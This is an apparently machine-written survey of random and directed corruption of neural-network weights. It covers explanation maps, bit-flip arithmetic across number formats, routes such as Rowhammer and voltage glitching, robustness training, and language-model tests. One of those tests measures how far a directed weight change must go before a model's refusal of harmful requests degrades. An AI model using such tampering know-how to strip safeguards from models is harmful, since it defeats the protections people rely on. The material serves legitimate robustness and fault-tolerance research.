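# Random parameter attacks on neural networks: what corrupted weights do to predictions and explanations

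## Weights, explanation maps and the ways of corrupting weights at random

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, which are then saved in a file and loaded into memory whenever the network is used. A random parameter attack changes only some of these stored values, and does so at random, without using gradients, data or any search for weak points. Here, "weights" means all the stored values, including the biases and normalisation values that some authors count separately.

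Researchers and engineers corrupt weights at random for three purposes. Security researchers study it as a crude way to sabotage a model. Engineers use it to simulate memory errors. People who study explanation methods, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to a prediction, use it to test whether the explanation changes when the weights do. Engineers hope the predictions survive the damage, whereas those testing explanations want them to change, because an explanation that looks the same after the network is destroyed is hard to trust.

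The term "random parameter attack" has no settled definition, and much of the relevant work uses other names. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses "parameter corruption", *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) uses "random bit errors", and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses "model parameter randomization test". Hardware researchers usually say "fault injection". Several of these names also cover deliberately chosen changes. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2022) lists fault injection, fault sneaking, stealth attacks and weight corruption as names for parameter perturbation attacks, and much of the work it describes aims to produce a particular wrong answer on a particular input. The name a paper uses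 is therefore a poor guide to whether the weights were picked at random or deliberately, so readers have to check the procedure.

### The network, its loss and its two gradients

A network is a function f(x, θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and θ is the set of all the weights. A simple example with two inputs and two weights is f(x, θ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The classifier outputs "yes" when this score is above zero and "no" otherwise. With w₁ = 0.05, w₂ = −0.03 and x = (2, 1), the score is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, so the output is "yes".

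Suppose the correct answer is yes. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that get the right answer, so it depends only on which side of zero each score falls. The loss is a finer measure, and training works by lowering it. A common choice when the correct answer is yes is log(1 + e^(−f)), which is 0.66 here and shrinks as the score rises. Corruption can raise the loss without changing the accuracy. If w₁ drifted from 0.05 down to just above 0.015, this prediction would stay the same, but the loss would rise throughout.

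A gradient is a list of rates of change, one for each number that can vary. Two gradients come up often and are easy to confuse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is about (−0.97, −0.48) in the example, which means that a small increase in w₁ lowers the loss by about 0.97 times that increase. Training uses this gradient to lower the loss, and a directed corruption (a weight change that someone chooses to cause a particular harm) can use it to raise the loss. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is (0.05, −0.03), which is the pair of weights. Most explanation maps start from this input gradient.

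Real networks stack many such sums. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the first layer as φ(W¹x + b¹). The second layer does the same to the first layer's output with its own W² and b², and so on to the last. Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of biases, and φ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As an error in an early layer passes through the later ones, it can grow, shrink or vanish at a ReLU.

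### How the main explanation maps work

An explanation map assigns a score to each input feature. Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many maps could fit a prediction, because an input with d features needs d scores but there is only one prediction to account for. Researchers narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the prediction, or to the difference between the prediction and the output for a neutral baseline input.

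The simplest map is the gradient, ∂f_c/∂x, where f_c is the score of class c. For colour images, one early method takes the largest absolute value over the three colour channels at each pixel. In the two-weight classifier, the map is (0.05, −0.03) for every input, so any change in the weights changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues use a similar linear function to explain why a map should depend on the weights.

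Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its feature. That gives (0.10, −0.03), which sums to the score of 0.07 and so satisfies completeness. In deeper networks completeness can fail, because the gradient describes the function only very close to the input. For example, a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on has a gradient of zero at x = 2. Gradient times input is therefore also zero, even though x produced the output of 1.

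Integrated Gradients deals with this problem, which the literature calls saturation. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x̄ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

For the flat-topped function and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the output.

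Guided Backpropagation changes the rule for computing the gradient. Software normally works backwards from the output to the input, and each ReLU lets the signal through only if it was active on the way forward. Guided Backpropagation also discards every negative value that reaches a ReLU on the way back. According to Wang and colleagues, a clear drawback is that the method cannot show that a feature counted against the prediction.

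Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image network rather than at the pixels. That layer produces a stack of coarse grids, A₁ to A_K, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get an importance ω_k. It then multiplies each grid by its importance, adds up the results, and sets negative totals to zero, giving ReLU(Σ ω_k A_k). This map shows only a rough region, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map to add pixel-level detail.

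Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it has assigned the whole score to the input features. The basic rule divides a unit's share among the units below it in proportion to what each contributed. Adebayo and colleagues cite a result that one common version, ε-LRP, is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases, so an experiment that includes both may in effect count one method twice.

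All these formulas contain the weights, directly or through the gradient, so corrupting the weights can alter any of the maps. But gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also include the input as a factor, which does not change when the weights are corrupted.

### The random operations

The simplest method, additive noise, adds a random number to each weight. Specifying the size of the noise is harder. Sun and colleagues bound the changes by ε and can also limit the number of weights changed to n. They draw a normally distributed number for each weight, keep the n largest in absolute value, and rescale the result to fit the bound. If the bound applies to each weight separately (the L∞ norm), every selected weight moves by exactly ε, up or down at random. If it applies to the Euclidean length of the whole list of changes (the L2 norm) and all weights may change, the result is a change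 of length ε in a random direction. The same ε can therefore move individual weights by very different amounts under the two norms. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25.6 million weights, an L2 change of length 1 spread over all the weights moves a typical weight by only 0.0002.

*TamperNN* (2019) presents a scheme for detecting changes to a deployed network. To find inputs that would reveal tampering, it adds a random value between −0.07 and +0.07 to every weight of two networks, and between −0.245 and +0.245 to every weight of a third. It keeps the noise low enough that overall accuracy falls only slightly, then looks for inputs whose classification still changes.

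Analog in-memory chips inherently add noise to weights because they store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, which can't be set exactly. *Over-the-Air Multi-Sensor Inference with Neural Networks Using Memristor-Based Analog Computing* (2025) models this programming error as normally distributed with zero mean and adds a further random error when the chip reads the weight. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), programming noise and the noise from converting between digital and analog signals outweigh the other sources of error in such chips.

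Multiplicative noise scales each weight by a random factor close to 1, so large weights change more than small ones and zero weights stay at zero. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) use this noise to improve explanation maps. They draw the factors from a normal distribution with mean 1, compute a map for each noisy copy of the network, and average the maps. They found ten copies enough. They recommend a noise level that lowers accuracy by about 5% of the gap between the original accuracy and chance, which on a balanced ten-class problem would mean a fall from 90% to 86%. Since noise at this strength is used to improve the maps, it would be odd to call it an attack.

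Random bit flips act on a weight's stored bits rather than on its numerical value. In the model of Stutz and colleagues, every bit of every weight flips with the same probability p, the bit error rate. Weights with more bits are therefore more likely to contain an error. At p = 1%, about 8% of 8-bit weights and more than a quarter of 32-bit weights contain at least one. Common error-correcting codes work poorly at that rate because they cannot correct several errors in one word, and 13.5% of 64-bit words would have two or more.

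The model comes from low-voltage memory. Running a chip's memory below its safe minimum voltage saves energy, but the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls. A cell that fails at one voltage is likely to fail at lower ones too. Errors in real chips are only approximately independent, and one of the chips that Stutz and colleagues show had faults aligned along columns. Other studies fix the number of flips instead of the rate, which makes small attacks easier to compare.

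A random sign flip replaces a randomly chosen weight w with −w, which keeps its magnitude and changes a single bit in floating-point formats. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) tested random sign flips on 48 image classifiers in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*. For many of the classifiers, even 100,000 random flips caused no consistent loss of accuracy, whereas a handful of well-chosen flips did.

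Shuffling moves weights to new positions without changing their values, so a histogram of the weights stays the same. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled weights 500 or 2,000 steps into training and then continued training. Networks shuffled as a whole or within layers did no better than networks reset to their original starting values, so the shuffling had erased the benefit of the early steps. Shuffling within single filters did slightly less harm, but it also moved the weights less far, which may fully explain the difference. These experiments show that the position of a value matters early in training, but they don't measure the effect of shuffling a finished network without training it further.

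Re-initialisation, the most drastic operation, discards the learned weights of a layer or of the whole network and draws new ones from the distribution used to initialise them before training. Adebayo and colleagues do this in two ways. In independent randomisation, they replace the weights of one layer and keep all others as trained. In cascading randomisation, they replace the layers successively from output to input until no learned weights remain.

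The term "re-initialisation" is easy to misread. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) use it to mean restoring a layer to the values it had at the start of its own training run, and use "re-randomisation" to mean drawing fresh values. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, with three layers of 256 units below the output layer. Drawing fresh values for any single layer reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, whereas restoring a layer's starting values did serious harm only in the first layer. A plausible reason is that the other layers had learned to work with those particular starting values, which a fresh draw does not reproduce.

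The effect also depends on architecture. In ResNets, whose blocks add their result to a copy of their input, many blocks tolerated even newly drawn random weights. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) again reports persistently high deviations in accuracy from re-randomising layers of a fully connected network. When an intervention left accuracy intact, the network's output distribution also stayed close to the original. From here on, "re-initialisation" means drawing new random weights.

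### Why the number format matters

Most of these operations mean the same thing in any storage format, but the effect of a bit flip depends on the format. Weights are usually stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign s, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m. The value is (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/2²³). The number 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so e is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit adds 128 to e and turns 0.05 into 1.6 × 2¹²³, about 1.7 × 10³⁷. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the same calculation for 0.15625, which becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵.

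An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale factor that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.05 is stored as the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary. In two's complement, the usual code for negative integers, the top bit counts for −128. Flipping it gives 5 − 128 = −123, so the weight becomes −1.23. At this scale, a single flip can change a weight by at most 1.28.

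| Format | Lowest bit flipped | Sign bit flipped | Top exponent or integer bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | changes by about 4 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.05 | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 16-bit float | changes by about 3 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.05 | about 3,300 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.04 | no separate sign bit | −1.23 |

When these values replace w₁ in the two-weight classifier and x = (2, 1), the integer flip gives a score of −2.49, which changes the answer to no. The floating-point flip gives a score of about 3.4 × 10³⁷, and the answer remains yes. This far larger error does not change the answer for this input, but it makes w₂ practically irrelevant, so the classifier now responds only to the sign of x₁. In a deep network, such a value enters the sums of the next layer, and after a few more multiplications it can exceed the format's largest number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The arithmetic then produces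 infinities and "not a number" results.

Only one bit in a 32-bit weight, the top exponent bit, is dangerous. If the weight is smaller than 2 in absolute value, as nearly all are in practice, flipping any of the other 31 bits leaves it below 2. An attacker who flips bits at random has an even chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit after 22 flips, while random sign flips never hit one. A study that flips only signs therefore measures something different from a study that flips any bit, even when both describe their corruption as random.

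Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, compared the formats on real hardware. They stored the weights of four image classifiers, in pieces of up to four megabytes, on a memory chip without error correction. They then fired one electromagnetic pulse at the chip from a coil and measured accuracy with the damaged piece in place. The pulse often set all or nearly all of the bits in a byte to one. In one piece of a ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and from about −3.4 × 10³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ after it. The accuracy of all three ResNets fell to near chance in both floating-point formats, wherever in the network the damaged piece was.

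Networks with integer weights did better, though unevenly. An 8-bit VGG-11, an older and larger design, kept 68.1% accuracy, close to its original level, after damage to the middle of the network, but dropped to 0.15% after damage to the front. The 8-bit ResNet-18 ended between 0.07% and 6.4% in the tabulated examples. A four-megabyte piece of a network holds four times as many 8-bit weights as 32-bit ones, so the integer networks had more weights damaged at a time. A bounded format limits how much each weight can change, but enough errors in the wrong place still ruin a network. The fault pattern stayed the same from day to day and after the chip had lost power, so the experiment is good evidence about formats but weaker evidence about errors that strike bits independently.

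### Who could corrupt the weights, and what a random attacker does not know

Someone has to be able to write to the stored weights, or a physical fault has to do it for them. Galil and colleagues list the deliberate routes:

- malicious software with system privileges, which can edit model files or memory directly
- compromised firmware in a disk controller or graphics card
- a peripheral device that can write to memory without going through the processor
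- Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows
- tampering with a graphics card's cache
- disturbing the voltage or clock frequency of a chip

Ageing hardware, low-voltage operation and the imprecision of analog memory can all corrupt weights by accident. An attacker can also lower a chip's voltage on purpose without controlling which bits change, so the line between attack and accident is not sharp.

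Hong and colleagues consider a cloud server on which the attacker's virtual machine shares physical memory with the victim's. They distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location, from a "blind" attacker, who can't control where the flips land. They treat the attacker's knowledge of the model as a separate question. This knowledge helps the surgical attacker a great deal, because they can use it to cause either minor or catastrophic damage, or even a wrong answer on one specific input. The blind attacker gains almost nothing from it because they can't choose which bits to flip.

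A purely random attacker does not know the architecture, the values of the weights, which weights lie in early layers, or where they are stored in memory. The attacker has no training or test data, cannot compute a loss or a gradient, and cannot predict what a given change will do. The attacker therefore cannot aim for a chosen wrong answer or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker controls only the kind and amount of corruption.

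An attack that uses no data can still be directed rather than random. The basic method of Galil and colleagues uses no data and never runs the network, but it reads the weights and picks large ones in early layers. It also shows that an attacker with full access to a model file would gain little by choosing weights at random. Random corruption is a realistic threat mainly when the attacker cannot precisely control which weights change, as with blind Rowhammer flips, a lowered voltage or an electromagnetic pulse. All these attacks damage the weights after training, whereas data poisoning alters the training data so that training itself produces harmful weights.

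## Why random noise does less harm than a chosen weight change

An attacker who knows the gradient of the loss can ruin a network with a much smaller change than one who changes its weights at random. Sun and colleagues measured this difference in networks for image classification, translation, language modelling and grammatical parsing, and explained it mathematically, mostly through geometry. In a space with millions of dimensions, one for each weight, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

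### Two changes of the same size

Sun and colleagues write the k weights under study as a list w and add a list of changes a. As described in the previous section, they limit both the size of the change and the number of weights changed, so the allowed changes form the set

S = {a : ‖a‖ₚ = ε and ‖a‖₀ ≤ n}

Here ‖a‖ₚ is the size of the change under the chosen norm, and ‖a‖₀ is the number of weights that change.

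They measure a network's vulnerability by the largest rise in loss that any allowed change can cause, the maximum of L(w + a) − L(w) over all a in S, and call this the "indicator". Computing it exactly would mean searching every allowed change, which is impossible for a large network, so they estimate it in two ways.

Both methods take a list v of k numbers and find the allowed change a that maximises aᵀv, the sum of the products of matching entries. In random corruption, v is the list of random numbers already described. In gradient-based corruption, v is the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights. Both methods select the n largest entries and rescale in the same way, so the comparison is fair: the two changes have the same size and alter the same number of weights. However, the gradient-based method needs data and must run the network on it once to get the gradient.

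### Why a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient

A small weight change a moves the loss by about aᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This equals εG cos θ, where ε is the L2 length of the change, G is the length of the gradient, and θ is the angle between them. A change along the gradient has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by about εG. A random change has a random cosine, which is negative half the time, and the loss then falls slightly.

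The likely size of that cosine depends on the number of dimensions, k. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient points along the first one, the cosine is the first entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's k entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/k, and a typical entry has a size of about 1/√k. The average absolute value is slightly smaller, about √(2/(πk)) when k is large.

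In the two-weight classifier from the previous section, a random change has on average 64% of the first-order effect of a directed one, up or down. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with about 21.8 million weights, the typical angle between a random change and the directed one is 89.99 degrees. The expected absolute cosine of that angle is 0.00017, so a random change has on average less than 0.02% of the directed effect.

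Drawing more random directions hardly helps. By Theorem 1 of Sun and colleagues, the absolute cosine x has a density proportional to (1 − x²)^((k−3)/2). With k in the millions, this is practically zero unless x is very small. For ResNet-34, about three random directions in a million have an absolute cosine above 0.001, and fewer than one in 10⁴⁰⁰ reach 0.01.

Sun and colleagues checked the prediction on an LSTM, an older type of language model. They made 10,000 random changes, each with an L2 length of 0.0005, and the loss moved by less than 0.00007 in 99.5% of the trials. They estimated, to first order, that a change of the same length along the gradient would move the loss by 0.044, more than 600 times as much. The random effects were still nearly three times larger than the geometric prediction, perhaps because it ignores curvature.

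### Curvature and the size of the noise

Since a random change is as likely to point down the gradient as up it, its first-order effect averages zero. The average loss still rises because of curvature. Let H be the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. The entries of a random change are uncorrelated and have an average square of ε²/k. The average rise in loss is then about

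ε² tr(H) / (2k)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. Dividing it by k gives the average curvature over all directions. Doubling the noise doubles the first-order effect but quadruples this one. With very small noise, each draw is close to a coin toss between a tiny rise and a tiny fall. Curvature dominates once ε exceeds roughly 2G√k/tr(H), and from there on random noise usually raises the loss.

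The division by k implies less harm in bigger networks only when the total length of the change, ε, is fixed, so that more weights share the same disturbance. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that a random perturbation of fixed norm did less harm to wider networks, and attributes most of the improvement to the smaller change in each weight. Faulty memory and analog chips instead disturb every weight by a similar amount however many there are, so ε grows with √k and the k cancels out.

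The main experiments of Sun and colleagues also limit the change to each weight (the L∞ norm), whereas Theorem 1 limits the L2 length. When every weight moves by ε, a directed change chooses each sign to increase the loss, which rises by about ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. With random signs, the effects mostly cancel, leaving a change in loss of around ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's ordinary length. The ratio of random to directed harm is therefore roughly ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁. If all the entries have the same size, this is 1/√k for k weights, or 0.0002 for ResNet-34. The ratio is higher if a few weights account for most of the gradient.

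### How trained networks fared

Before corruption, ResNet-34 correctly classifies 72.5% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Guessing would score 0.1%. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent after each kind of corruption, where ε is the change to each selected weight.

| ε | All weights, random | All weights, directed | 100 weights, random | 100 weights, directed |
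|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 72.5 | 62.2 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.001 | about 72.5 | 22.2 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.1 | about 72.5 | about 72.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 72.5 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 72.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.001, random noise lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while the directed change lowered it by 50.3. At 0.01 the random noise did serious damage too, and at 0.1 both kinds of change reduced the network to guessing. The difference is more striking when only 100 weights change, which is fewer than one in 200,000 of the network's weights. Moving 100 well-chosen weights by 1 made the classifier useless, but moving 100 random weights by the same amount had no visible effect.

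In practice, though, a directed change has a much smaller advantage over random noise than the geometry suggests. To do about as much damage as a directed change to all of ResNet-34's weights, random noise had to move each weight roughly ten times as far. Across the other tasks, the factor was between about ten and a hundred when all weights could change. The geometric ratio of thousands applies to very small changes. At the sizes that break a network, curvature and higher-order effects dominate, and they do not require the noise to line up with the gradient.

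For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues computed the gradient on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy, because the training set was too large. This favours the directed attack, but they found the same pattern in their other experiments, which used gradients from the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a directed change of 0.001 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 36.1%, while random noise of the same size had no measurable effect.

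Their directed attack takes only a single gradient step. They prove that this step comes close to the worst allowed change when ε is small enough, but the proof assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) around the trained weights. For the table's all-weight columns, the error term also grows in proportion to k. The directed figures are therefore a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do. Attacks that search repeatedly have since broken much larger models by flipping a handful of bits.

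These figures come from networks of 2020 and earlier. Newer measurements also show that small random noise usually does little, but its effect varies a lot between networks. *FLARE* (2026) added normally distributed noise to 616 trained flow models (networks that estimate probability distributions), scaling the noise to the average size of the weights in each part of the model. With noise of up to 5%, the median loss changed by less than 0.03%. Yet even at 2%, the worst-affected model's loss rose by 9.58%, and a test on one or two networks could easily miss such a case.

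Part of the variation comes from how safely a model makes its correct predictions. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) computed a "margin-to-spread ratio" from the tokens (pieces of text) that each of 72 language models, with 30 to 600 million weights, predicted correctly. Models with a higher ratio generally tolerated more weight perturbation before their loss rose by a set amount (rank correlation 0.83).

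### Which weights do the most damage

Sun and colleagues also made directed changes to one component at a time. When they changed ten weights, normalisation layers were the most sensitive part of both ResNet-34 and a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that translated German into English. Normalisation layers rescale and shift the signals passing through them, so a small error in one can disrupt all the later layers. Convolutional layers were more sensitive than fully connected ones, probably because the network applies each convolutional filter across the whole image. Embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each word, held up fairly well because ten corrupted weights affect only a few words. Attention layers were also fairly robust, but Sun and colleagues could not explain why.

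Random changes to 100 weights do so little partly because they usually miss the normalisation layers. In ResNet-34, these layers have about 17,000 of the 21.8 million trainable weights, so a random draw of 100 misses all of them more than nine times in ten.

The position of the changed weights also matters, but the pattern is less consistent. When Sun and colleagues changed 100 weights in one of ResNet-34's four groups of layers, the last group was the most robust on both image sets, while the order of the other three varied. Some captions in their appendix call the early layers more robust, which contradicts the main text and most of the numbers. In the Transformer's decoder, which writes the translation, the top layer was by far the least robust. A directed change of L2 length 2 to that layer cut the translation score from 35.33 to 1.97, while the same change to any of the other five decoder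 layers left it at 31 or above.

Weights can also be chosen without gradients. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, used layer-wise relevance propagation, the explanation method described earlier, to score weights instead of pixels. In AlexNet with handwritten digits and VGG16 with CIFAR-10, they flipped bits in randomly chosen weights, in the largest weights, or in the weights with the highest relevance scores. In both networks, random flips did the least harm, flips in the largest weights did more, and flips in the most relevant weights did the most. The results appear mainly as curves, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences.

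The choice of bit also affects what this experiment measures. The published algorithm flips bit 29 of a 32-bit weight, counting from zero, which is the second-highest exponent bit. In a weight of ordinary size that bit is already 1, so flipping it divides the weight by 2⁶⁴ and effectively deletes it. It makes sense that a network survives random deletions better than the loss of the weights on which its predictions most depend. The ranking might differ for flips of the top exponent bit, which can make even a minor weight enormous.

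Soroush and colleagues then used the relevance scores to protect the network. They stored three copies of each weight in the top 1% by relevance and used the majority value. AlexNet then lost at most 2% of its accuracy under bit flips, whereas accuracy fell below 30% when they protected the largest 1% of weights instead. However, their algorithm as written injects faults only into the protected weights, which is an easier test than spreading faults over the entire network.

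### Training networks to withstand corruption

If a few steep directions cause most of the danger, training can try to avoid places that have them. At each training step, Sun and colleagues compute the gradient-based change â, apply it temporarily, and minimise a mixture of the normal and the corrupted loss:

(1 − α) L(w) + α L(w + â)

To first order, the worst-case loss under a limited weight corruption is the normal loss plus a penalty proportional to the gradient's norm. This is the L2 norm if the limit is on the corruption's L2 length, and the L1 norm if the limit applies to each weight separately. Training on this loss favours weights where the normal loss is not very steep in any direction.

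The method raised the accuracy of all five test networks even without corruption. Accuracy rose from 94.26% to 96.12% on CIFAR-10, but only from 66.56% to 67.06% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The gains under directed corruption were larger. With a change of L2 length 0.2, the CIFAR-10 network kept 87.92% accuracy, compared with 71.44% for the ordinary network. At length 0.5, though, its accuracy fell to 21.42%, not far above the ordinary network's 13.77%. The training therefore mainly increases the size of the change needed to cause failure. If the temporary change used in training is too large, it also interferes with learning and lowers normal accuracy.

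These experiments don't show whether training against the worst direction also protects against random noise. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues tested this in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) by comparing two training methods. Random-weight perturbation adds fresh noise to the weights at every training step. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which closely resembles the method above, computes its update after one step up the gradient. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and then added noise scaled to the largest weight in each filter. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best training strength chosen separately for each noise level.

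| Test noise σ | Ordinary training | Random-noise training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| 0.02 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.07 | 47.1 | 61.4 | 53.6 |

SAM worked better against weak noise, while random-noise training worked better against strong noise. The paper attributes SAM's weakness to its large steps, which early in training push the model into flat regions where the gradient is too small to learn from. Increasing the perturbation gradually during training reduced the problem and raised the best scores at σ = 0.07 to 65.3% for random-noise training and 60.2% for SAM.

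Jacobson and colleagues also found that training worked best with noise stronger than that expected in use. At σ = 0.07, training with 0.08 gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for training with 0.07. At σ = 0.02 the benefit was only 0.01 points, far below the variation between runs, so using stronger training noise matters mainly for noisy hardware. Their simulations of two analog memory types were consistent with this. Random-noise training raised accuracy from 65.6% to 74.0% on the noisier type, but scored slightly below ordinary training on the quieter one, where SAM scored slightly above it.

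Training cannot compensate for every kind of distortion. In *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training*, Fang and Wang (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 under each of six simulated distortions. The network recovered nearly all its accuracy under additive noise, multiplicative noise and a simple form of voltage loss. Training also worked when some weights were stuck at fixed values, as long as enough others could still change. It failed when the distortion depended in a complicated way on both weights and inputs, because the gradients became erratic. It also failed when the hardware rounded each layer's output, because a rounding function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. At least for rounding, there is a known workaround that substitutes an artificial gradient. Fang and Wang tested only one network with one basic training method.

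### Random directions in large language models

The contrast between random and directed changes is even sharper in language models with billions of weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, in random directions. They then tested the models' general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The stable region, which they call a basin, was wider in larger models. When they instead took steps of the same length in the worst direction they could find, the models lost every tested ability at the smallest step plotted.

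To check whether results from a few random directions hold more generally, Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the model's refusal score intact at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. The test covered only one model and one ability. The flat floor of the basin also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Measures based on the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers change smoothly, so the noise affects the model before any score drops.

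Tolerance of random noise gives only slight protection against directed changes. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for a model whose score is averaged over random noise. For Qwen2.5-7B, with noise of 0.003 per weight and an average refusal score of 90%, the guaranteed score falls to 50% once someone moves the weights about 0.004 in the worst direction. The random noise has a length of about 260, because it is spread over some 7.6 billion weights. That is nearly 70,000 times the length of the directed change, and the ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is also why the cosine in ResNet-34 is tiny. The real model may well withstand larger directed changes than the bound guarantees.

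*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar comparison with an edit intended to make a 14-billion-weight model forget certain material. Random noise of nearly the same L2 length did not make the model forget that material. The noise still did some harm, as accuracy was 0.562 with it and 0.668 in the reference model.

Random weight changes can noticeably affect a model, and some improve it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added normally distributed noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that many of the changes improved performance on a given task. The share of changes that helped rose with model size. The copies that gained most on one task tended to get worse at others. They then drew up to 5,000 random changes, kept the best copies and had them vote on answers. This matched or beat standard methods of further training in most of their tests, although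 part of the gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

This result does not contradict the geometry, which describes how very small changes affect the loss averaged over a dataset. Noise of 0.005 per weight in a model with 32 billion weights is a larger change, with an L2 length of about 900, and accuracy on one set of mathematics problems can rise even when the general loss also rises. The result is harder to reconcile with the flat basins that Chen and colleagues describe. Differences between tasks may explain some of the conflict, since Chen and colleagues also found narrower basins for coding than for refusals in two of their three models.

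The improvements also do not appear in every model or for every behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes per model and tested the best 20 on questions not used to select them. On school mathematics problems, the search found improved copies in 12 of 18 models. For the three behaviours that only a narrow range of weights could produce, it found none in any model. Finding a good copy requires running every candidate on test questions and keeping the best, so the procedure is a search rather than a random attack.

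## Random bit flips in large models

The random noise in the previous section changed every weight slightly, whereas a memory fault changes only a few of a model's billions of weights, sometimes enormously. The geometry of random directions is of little help here because it assumes a small change. Most such faults do no visible harm to a language model, but a single flipped bit can make it write nonsense.

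### How one flipped weight spreads

A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of blocks, about 30 in a mid-sized model. In each block, an attention part lets the tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the list rather than replacing it. Nearly all the weights belong to linear layers, which compute every output as a weighted sum of the inputs:

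y_ik = Σ_j x_ij W_jk

Here x_ij is the value of input channel j for token i, and W_jk is the weight from channel j to output k. If a fault changes this weight by Δ, output k changes by x_ij Δ for every token i in the text.

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced the effect of a flipped bit in a weight through a model. The error first filled a single column of the layer's output, which is one channel across all tokens. The next linear layer mixed that channel into all of its own channels, so the error spread to that layer's entire output. When they instead flipped a bit in a computed value, the error at first affected only one token, and a normalisation layer then masked it. Across their experiments, faults in weights did more harm than faults in calculations.

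As in the earlier examples, the size of Δ depends on the bit position and the number format. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as a 32-bit float, so flipping the top exponent bit can produce an equally extreme change in either format. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) rank integers as the most robust format, followed by 16-bit floats, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. The results of Sun, Coalson and colleagues fit that order.

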